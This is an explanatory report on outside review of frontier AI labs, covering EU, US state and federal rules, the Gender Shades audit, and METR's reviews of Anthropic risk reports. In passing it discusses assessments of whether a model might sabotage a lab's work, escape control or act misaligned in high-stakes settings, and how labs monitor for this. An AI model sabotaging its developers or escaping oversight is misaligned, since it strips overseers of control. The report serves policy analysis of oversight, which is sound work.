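Researchers mostly can't answer questions about consent, energy use and labor by talking to a model, but they can sometimes find evidence without the lab's cooperation. In January 2023, Time used documents and workers' accounts to report that a contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label disturbing text for OpenAI. Workers can describe their own pay and conditions, though confidentiality agreements may make them afraid to talk.

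## Laws and government agreements that require outside review

Researchers need a lab's permission to see its records, and the lab can usually withdraw it. Governments have begun to change this through four kinds of laws and agreements. Some laws require a company to have outsiders evaluate it. Others require it to share data or models with people who qualify, including people it would never have invited. A third kind licenses evaluators who are competent and independent, but doesn't by itself require anyone to hire them. Finally, a company can make a voluntary pledge to a government, though the pledge may be impossible to enforce.

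For an ethics researcher, the harms a rule covers matter as much as its force.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds that requirement. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that refuse must show this some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

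Under that chapter, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. Evaluators qualify if they know the subject, have experience in testing models, can keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. The company chooses them. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

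The second exception could become a loophole, because few organizations can do this work and the company judges the applicants. But a lab that already works with METR or Apollo Research could hardly claim that no qualified evaluators exist.

The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify a level. Charnock and colleagues designed their three access levels partly to fill that gap. The Code does give examples of what evaluators may need, such as a model's internal activations, its system prompt and a version with few safeguards. A lab could still argue that black-box access is appropriate for a particular risk, and an evaluator who disagreed would have to persuade the lab or complain to the EU's AI Office.

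After release, companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought and a version with minimal safeguards. Companies can't train on the evaluators' tests without permission. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators, in court or by technical means such as closing an account, for testing the model or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

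This is close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and better than anything in the American labs' own policies. Its main weakness is that it protects only "independent external evaluators", whom the company selects using criteria it publishes. A graduate student who tests ChatGPT from an ordinary account may not qualify.

The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, such as threats to public mental health, privacy and non-discrimination. A psychologist with experience in testing models could qualify to evaluate manipulation. Before she could evaluate emotional dependence, the lab would have to accept it as a systemic risk, because the Code's definition of manipulation covers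 strategic attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers.

The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### A right to platform data

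Article 40 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets researchers get internal data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large". No AI law yet gives researchers such access.

A researcher applies to a national regulator and describes the data she needs. She must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that she can protect the data, and promise to publish her results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes within 15 days, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

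The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which the act defines broadly enough to cover much of what ethics researchers study, including discrimination, harm to children, and serious damage to people's physical or mental well-being.

The Commission has enforced the access rules to some extent. In December 2025, it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Access to public data is easier to enforce than access to internal records, which platforms have more reason to withhold.

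For chatbots, this right applies only if the service is designated under the act. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, so size is unlikely to prevent its designation. But lawmakers wrote the act with social networks and search engines in mind. A psychologist might get data on how often teenagers return to a service late at night, but have no right to the model checkpoints that would show whether a round of training caused this behavior.

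### Illinois and California

Illinois has gone further than any other American state in requiring outside review. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The first audits are due from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer qualifies as large, whichever is later. The act sets detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publication of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The comparable laws in California and New York require no audit.

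The developer hires an auditor to check whether it has met its obligations under the act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). One of those obligations is to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so the company writes many of the rules the auditor checks. If the framework promises a test for biological weapons before each release, the auditor can find out whether staff ran the test properly, but may have much less to say about whether it was hard enough.

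An ethics researcher could probably work on an Illinois audit if her team had the necessary technical skills, but the audit wouldn't cover most of the questions she usually studies. For example, a company could pass even if its model gave worse medical advice to Spanish speakers.

California has separated the licensing of outside reviewers from any requirement to use them. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to work out by January 2028 how to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, sees it as carrying out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI, according to his office. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

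Under the final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, though, the court can consider an audit done to a recognized standard as evidence, but not conclusive evidence. This gives companies a reason to volunteer for an audit, though it also gives careless ones a reason to look for an undemanding auditor.

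SB 813's scope suits ethics researchers better than the Illinois act's because it refers to the risks of an AI system in general, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. Universities and nonprofits can apply to become independent verification organizations (IVOs), so a university center that audits hiring tools for discrimination could plausibly become one. It would need technical staff, and it could charge the companies it assesses market rates as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

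The agency still has much to decide, including what counts as a conflict of interest. It must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer, labor and civil society groups are listed only among those it should consult "as appropriate". This guarantees AI companies, but not ethics researchers, a part in shaping the criteria for the companies' own auditors.

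IVOs must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance. The law doesn't require them to publish what they find at a particular company. Connecticut has its own pilot program for verification organizations.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives that would combine a duty to be evaluated, a duty to give access and a license. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four co-sponsors from both parties. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

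The bill has two levels of review. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit like the one in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO for continuous assessment. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer follows it, so it could object to the test that was too easy.

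A Commerce Department official would license organizations after finding that they were independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. The developer would choose one of the licensed organizations, whereas Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body assign one.

The assessment would work like this:

1. The IVO gets unredacted records, systems and interviews with staff. The company can impose security rules, but only narrow ones, and the IVO must report any serious limits on its access.
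2. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the government and the company at the same time.
3. The company has 14 days to explain what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of the answer.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a redacted version with reasons for the redactions.

The second step would make a big difference because an official would already have the full text, whereas the labs' voluntary programs generally let the company see a report first and negotiate over it. The official could also review a redaction at the request of the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general. An outside scientist or a member of Congress who thought a redaction too broad would have to persuade one of those attorneys general to request a review.

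If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. The embedded evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable legal backing.

Outside an emergency, a company could be fined up to $1 million a day under the bill for refusing access or failing to respond to a report. The bill sets no fine for responding on time and rejecting the advice, although later regulations could require some corrective action.

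Under this standard, a company passes if its safeguards are good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would probably bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. If the IVO simply multiplied probability by damage, the expected loss would be $20 billion and the model would pass easily. Many people would not accept a 2% chance of a disaster that large, especially if the benefits went mostly to others. It would be sensible for an IVO to employ ethicists, because deciding who may impose such a risk on whom is as much an ethical question as an engineering one.

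The bill's definition of harm would limit outside reviewers mainly to catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, acted criminally without human supervision, or escaped control. If a chatbot encouraged 60 users to harm themselves in separate conversations, that would probably not qualify. An ethics researcher could still work on catastrophic risks by joining an IVO or subcontracting for one.

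King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it doesn't write technical standards into law. Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, likewise wants a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Flexibility is an advantage because a test written into law in 2026 might be useless by 2028.

IVOs would be less accountable than Fathom suggests. Victims of a disaster generally could not sue the IVO that had approved the model unless they could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would become an IVO, because a lawsuit over one missed warning could bankrupt a small nonprofit. But with this protection, the main pressure on an IVO would be the threat of losing its license.

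An IVO could keep its license after a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored. This rewards evaluators for reporting problems, but it could also encourage them to recommend so many fixes that an urgent warning is hard to find in the report.

### The White House Accord

The companies have promised President Trump some outside review without any of these mechanisms. He signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and a committee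 of independent directors receives everyone's reports and sees that problems get fixed.

The accord covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, alignment, and models that break into other systems, but it doesn't mention discrimination, privacy or users' mental health.

Trump called his AI "constitution" "morally binding". It creates no legal requirement and has no penalty, though it leaves open the possibility that laws will follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation Washington's response to a series of safety failures. Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

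A vague pledge can still be useful, since critics such as Mowshowitz can measure a company against it. But this one is easy to keep because it doesn't define an independent evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it sets no qualifications and no rules on conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. Her firm sells AI assessments and would gain from formal standards, but she is right about these omissions. For example, a consultancy that helped design a lab's monitoring could apparently be hired to evaluate it.

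Other federal arrangements are voluntary too, and harder to examine. In May 2026, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In August, the White House declined to publish its framework for reviewing new models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026). The government may need to keep parts of such a framework secret, such as the exact questions in a weapons test, but it is hard to see why it can't tell the public which harms it looks for.

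### Who could take part

| Measure | Who chooses the evaluator | Harms covered | Could an ethics researcher qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The company | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, plus other systemic risks it identifies | Yes, most easily on manipulation |
| EU Digital Services Act, access to data | A regulator approves researchers who apply | Discrimination, harm to children, well-being and other systemic risks | Yes, if she belongs to a research organization |
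| Illinois SB 315 | The company | Catastrophic risks | Probably, as a member of an audit team |
| California SB 813 | A company that wants a review | AI risks in general | Yes, through a university or nonprofit that the state designates |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The company, from a licensed list | Catastrophic risks | Yes, within an IVO or as its subcontractor |
| White House Accord | The company | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and misaligned models | Possibly, since it sets no qualifications |

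Of these laws and agreements, only the Digital Services Act lets a researcher choose her own question and get an official to make the company share its records. Under the others, she needs a company to hire her or her organization, and usually to agree that her subject is a serious risk.

### Whether mandates would work

The best argument for a mandate is that voluntary review puts the labs that take it seriously at a disadvantage. Suppose one lab lets evaluators in and they report 12 weaknesses in its monitoring. A competitor with 30 weaknesses lets nobody in and looks safer. If both must be evaluated, customers can compare them, and the first lab no longer looks worse for being honest.

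In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor warns that without rules, auditors who do the work properly will lose business to those who don't. A careful review takes longer and costs more, and a company that only needs a certificate has little reason to pay for it.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows how little a mandate for outside review can achieve. Since 2023, it has required employers who use these tools to get an annual independent audit for bias and publish a summary. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The rest weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in a decision, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell which employers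 are exempt and which are ignoring the law.

The frontier laws avoid that mistake because who has to comply depends on computing power, revenue and spending, and only a handful of companies are large enough. They are more vulnerable to another kind of box-ticking, where the auditor confirms that the company held the required meetings and kept the required documents, but nobody checks whether the model is safe. The risk is greater under the Illinois law than under the FRONTIER Act.

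Judging safety directly is harder, though. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. METR, for example, had trouble finding an upper limit to Claude Mythos 5's abilities. If a law requires a clear verdict every six months, an evaluator may feel pressure to give one that the evidence doesn't support. Regulators should accept "we could not establish this" as a finding and count it against release. Otherwise, a mandate will produce confident reports with little evidence behind them.

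A mandate could also make capture worse. A few licensed firms would depend on a few very large clients, and staff would move between the firms and the agency that licenses them. Desai also warns that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this by putting its heaviest duties on companies that have spent at least $10 billion. It would also have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the IVOs are still independent.

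These are good reasons to write mandates carefully but weak reasons to prefer pledges, since a lab can just as easily capture an evaluator it hires voluntarily. The more serious problem for ethics researchers is that most of the new rules would fund a large profession devoted to catastrophic risk without addressing everyday harms. Lawmakers could cheaply fix part of this by extending the European right to data to cover widely used chatbots. A psychologist who wants to know how many lonely users have become dependent on a chatbot could then apply to a regulator for the data, and the lab would have 15 days to object.

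## What labs changed after outside findings

Suppose a psychologist shows that a chatbot discourages lonely users from ending conversations, and two months later the lab releases a version that does it less. Her study may have caused the improvement, or the lab might have been working on the problem already or responding to a newspaper, a large customer or a new law.

### Telling influence from coincidence

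A finding can't have influenced a change that a lab made before hearing about it. But the lab may have heard about the finding weeks before publication. Invited evaluators usually send the lab a draft, so a change announced the day before a report comes out may still be a response to it.

The lab's own explanation is useful evidence if it names the finding and the specific change. General thanks to outside experts are weaker evidence, since they make almost any product look more responsible. A lab may also have reasons to deny outsiders credit. If users are suing it, for example, admitting that a study revealed a danger could help the users' case.

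A comparison group is the best protection against mistaking coincidence for influence. Suppose the psychologist tests four chatbots in January and names two of them in her study. By August, the share of conversations in which the chatbots discourage users from leaving has fallen from 12% to 4% for the two she named and from 11% to 8% for the other two. If the named chatbots would otherwise have improved as much as the others, naming them accounts for about 5 points of the 8-point fall. But with only two companies in each group, one unrelated round of training could produce that difference. And if the other companies also read her study and fixed their products, the comparison would understate its effect.

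### The Gender Shades audit

The best-designed real case involves face analysis software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how accurately commercial products could tell men's faces from women's. In two existing collections of test photographs, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could score well on them while failing on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled photographs of members of parliament, of whom about 45% were women and 46% had darker skin.

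They ran the test in May 2017 on products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). On December 19 they sent all three companies the paper with the company names removed, and in February 2018 they published it with the names. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products from the first audit in August 2018 and added two, from Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between a product's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best. In 2018, all five products did worst on darker-skinned women and best on lighter-skinned men.

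| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

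There is strong evidence that the first audit influenced the companies it covered. All three released new versions within about six months of receiving the paper, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced theirs. The two companies that the first audit didn't cover performed in 2018 much as the other three had in 2017.

The comparison is imperfect, however. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't pick them at random. They chose Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, and Amazon after news that it was promoting its face recognition technology and that customers were using it. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if three competitors had independently decided to fix the same weakness in the same few months.

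The second test also gave the public an alternative to a misleading figure from IBM. IBM had built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, which removed many of the difficult faces.

Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once put pressure on each of them, because none wanted to be the one that failed to improve. They also kept the photographs private, so the companies couldn't train on them. But the first paper contained enough detail for a company to assemble a similar set, and a product could have improved more on photographs of politicians than on other faces.

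Racial disparities remained common in face recognition after the audit. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of them on whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM's attempt to improve its data also created a new ethical problem, because the company built a more varied collection from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to this use of their faces.

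The companies made their biggest decisions in June 2020, when IBM left the face recognition market and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police, at least temporarily. Campaigners and lawmakers had been citing Gender Shades for two years, so the audit probably influenced these decisions. But the companies acted during nationwide protests for racial equality, and the audit's effect can't be separated from that of the protests.

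### How far the result applies to chatbots

An audit will probably have less effect if it asks a company to act against its commercial interest. The companies in the first audit gave up little by responding, because they reduced their overall error as well as the gap, which made their gender classifiers better products. But lonely users may spend less time with a chatbot that stops discouraging them from leaving, and the lab may lose revenue.

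Chatbot behavior is also harder to score. Each photograph in Gender Shades had a label that the company could check its system's answer against, but the clinicians OpenAI consulted sometimes disagreed about whether a chatbot's answer was acceptable. A lab that disliked an audit of emotional dependence could plausibly dispute the scoring, which would have been difficult for IBM to do with Gender Shades.

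The method should work best for problems such as a hiring assistant that gives lower ratings to Black applicants, or medical advice that is less accurate in Swahili. A researcher can measure such problems with ordinary access, the problems embarrass the company, and fixing them makes the product more useful. She could improve on the Gender Shades design by also testing a few extra chatbots at the start without publishing their results. At the second test, she would have the earlier figures that Raji and Buolamwini lacked for Amazon and Kairos. She would have to decide whether it was fair to those chatbots' users to keep quiet about a flaw for several months.

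### METR's reviews in the spring of 2026

METR's influence on Anthropic is harder to judge because there is no comparison group. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks its models pose, and METR has reviewed several. In the first case, METR (2026) examined the February 11 version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. Anthropic sent METR a revised version on March 3, and METR expected the public version to include the same changes.

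In May, METR published a more critical review of another report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR agreed with this conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence for it was inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field during months of public use.

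METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Opus 4.6 had become too good for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

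Five of the 16 employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly said so. METR also worried that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the results toward lower risk, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured anyone strongly.

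METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. By April 27, METR had written two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make two corrections. The corrections were to say that one employee had not answered the question directly and to add "modest" to the description of the improvements in the survey question.

This is good evidence that METR could get a factual error corrected, since it had found the error in unpublished material and told Anthropic about it. The two corrections would make Anthropic's account of the survey more accurate without improving the survey itself. In its updated review, METR still had significant objections to the range of answers, the reliability of employees' guesses and the argument as a whole.

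One of those objections may have had a larger effect. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously while people were still directing it, so ruling out full automation wasn't enough. It also recommended that Anthropic report earlier signs of acceleration. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February. Anthropic's policy now covers a doubling in the pace of progress as well as full automation. The report also discusses leading indicators.

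These changes fit METR's advice, but Anthropic was already monitoring for acceleration in February and needed new measures anyway because its models had outgrown the old ones. METR may have strengthened the case for a change Anthropic was already considering.

In another correction in August, unrelated to METR's review, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had overlooked the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. METR had not reviewed the sections on biological and chemical weapons, so its agreement that the risk from automated research was very low gave readers no assurance about this problem.

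### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

By autumn, METR and Anthropic were discussing whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress, which was an early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had not, but METR concluded in November that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Brinsa reports that METR calculated from the private version of the report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

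The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but under Anthropic's policy it matters which side of the threshold the company is on. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. The article also follows Anthropic's statements to investors as the company prepared to go public.

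| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 26 | Anthropic warns investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | It adds that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and that it has missed such an acceleration before |
| November 5 | METR publishes its review |
| November 9 | Anthropic says in a system card that Claude Mythos 5.2 has probably not met the threshold |
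| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has determined that the threshold is met |

Anthropic changed its position within five days of METR's review, but it had already told investors on November 2 that it was close, so the timing doesn't show that the review forced the change. METR may still have influenced it earlier. METR had been studying the company since August, and Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings before publication, so Anthropic could easily have known what METR thought by the end of October.

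There are other explanations. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's own estimate of the speedup had reached at least 1.5 in September and about 1.7 in a later system card, so the company might have reached 2 without outside help. A company selling shares also has a strong legal incentive to disclose a serious risk before investors buy them. Anthropic also said it based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, while METR's doubt about July concerned models that already existed.

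METR's public report changed Cotra's view of the question, and she concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the hidden evidence.

METR probably contributed to Anthropic's decision, but we can't tell how much from the public record. It also isn't clear what the decision has changed, and Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to watch for dangerous behavior by employees and models. It also plans more ambitious security research and more systematic tests of alignment. If Anthropic introduces these measures over the next few months, that will be much better evidence of a practical effect than a sentence in a prospectus.

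### Safeguards, release dates and decisions to build

Correcting a document takes a lab very little effort. Fixing a safeguard takes engineers' time, and a lab that delays a release or abandons a product can lose customers.

Outside testers have sometimes led labs to fix their safeguards. OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after an outside test. It also said it had fixed the flaw that the UK's AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5. The lab's reason for acting is usually clear in cases like these, because the tester gave it a specific problem that its own staff had missed or underestimated.

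Someone with no formal role can have a similar effect. According to The Next Web, an outside tip led Anthropic to confirm in April 2026 that a few contractors had gained access to models they weren't supposed to use, including Mythos Preview. The route they used had stayed open for several weeks.

The clearest case since 2025 of ethics researchers or clinicians influencing a lab is clinicians' work on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI was also facing alarming reports about what had happened to some users, so the clinicians' work better explains how OpenAI changed the responses than why it decided to work on them.

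There seems to be no equally well-documented case since 2025 in which outside research on bias, privacy or data workers' conditions led a frontier lab to change a model. Labs may have made such changes without announcing them. For example, an engineer can add training examples after reading a paper about bias, and the company has no duty to disclose the change or what prompted it. Labs also publish so little about data workers that outsiders might struggle to detect either poor pay or an improvement in it.

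There is less evidence that outside findings delayed releases. OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult mode after its well-being advisers opposed it, but employees and investors had objected too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February although Apollo Research had said it needed more time for a formal assessment. METR's disagreement with Anthropic in November doesn't appear to have delayed Mythos 5.2, whose system card is dated four days after the review.

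OpenAI's adult mode comes closest to a case of outside advice stopping a frontier lab from offering a product, though OpenAI is free to return to the idea. None of METR's published reviews of Anthropic led the company to announce that it would not build a model.

Evaluators say little about what labs did with their findings. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters and covering March to June, describes the access METR obtained, the incidents it studied and the weaknesses it found in monitoring, but doesn't name any change a lab made in response. Donors would presumably want to hear about such changes, so either METR knew of few important ones, it saw informing the public as its main job, or confidentiality prevented it from saying more.

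A lab could keep a simple public log of important findings, recording when it received each one, whether it already knew about it, what it decided, and when it made any change. Outsiders could then check the timing without reconstructing it from system cards and statements to investors. The log could leave out details that would help an attacker.

### Findings that labs rejected or left alone

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some of its reviewers' suggestions. When a lab explains why it rejected advice, outsiders can examine and dispute its reasons. A later incident might also show that the reviewers were right.

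Some companies answer a question the researcher didn't ask. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition software and criticized the results, Amazon replied that banning technologies because someone might abuse them would leave people worse off. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why the software made more mistakes on some faces than on others.

A company can also accept a concern but decline to act on it alone. Zinner reports that Anthropic, in its policy, recommends stricter precautions for the whole industry than it promises to take itself, and writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's worry about falling behind less careful competitors is reasonable, but every other lab can say the same. An outside finding that calls for an expensive precaution may therefore persuade all the labs without any of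 them adopting it.

An unused power to ask for outside advice is harder to interpret. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors, may request an external review of a risk report. It had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz assessed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The trustees may have thought METR's work was enough, but METR's October review covered only one section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report Anthropic gave them. Mowshowitz thinks the trust should at least request a review next time.
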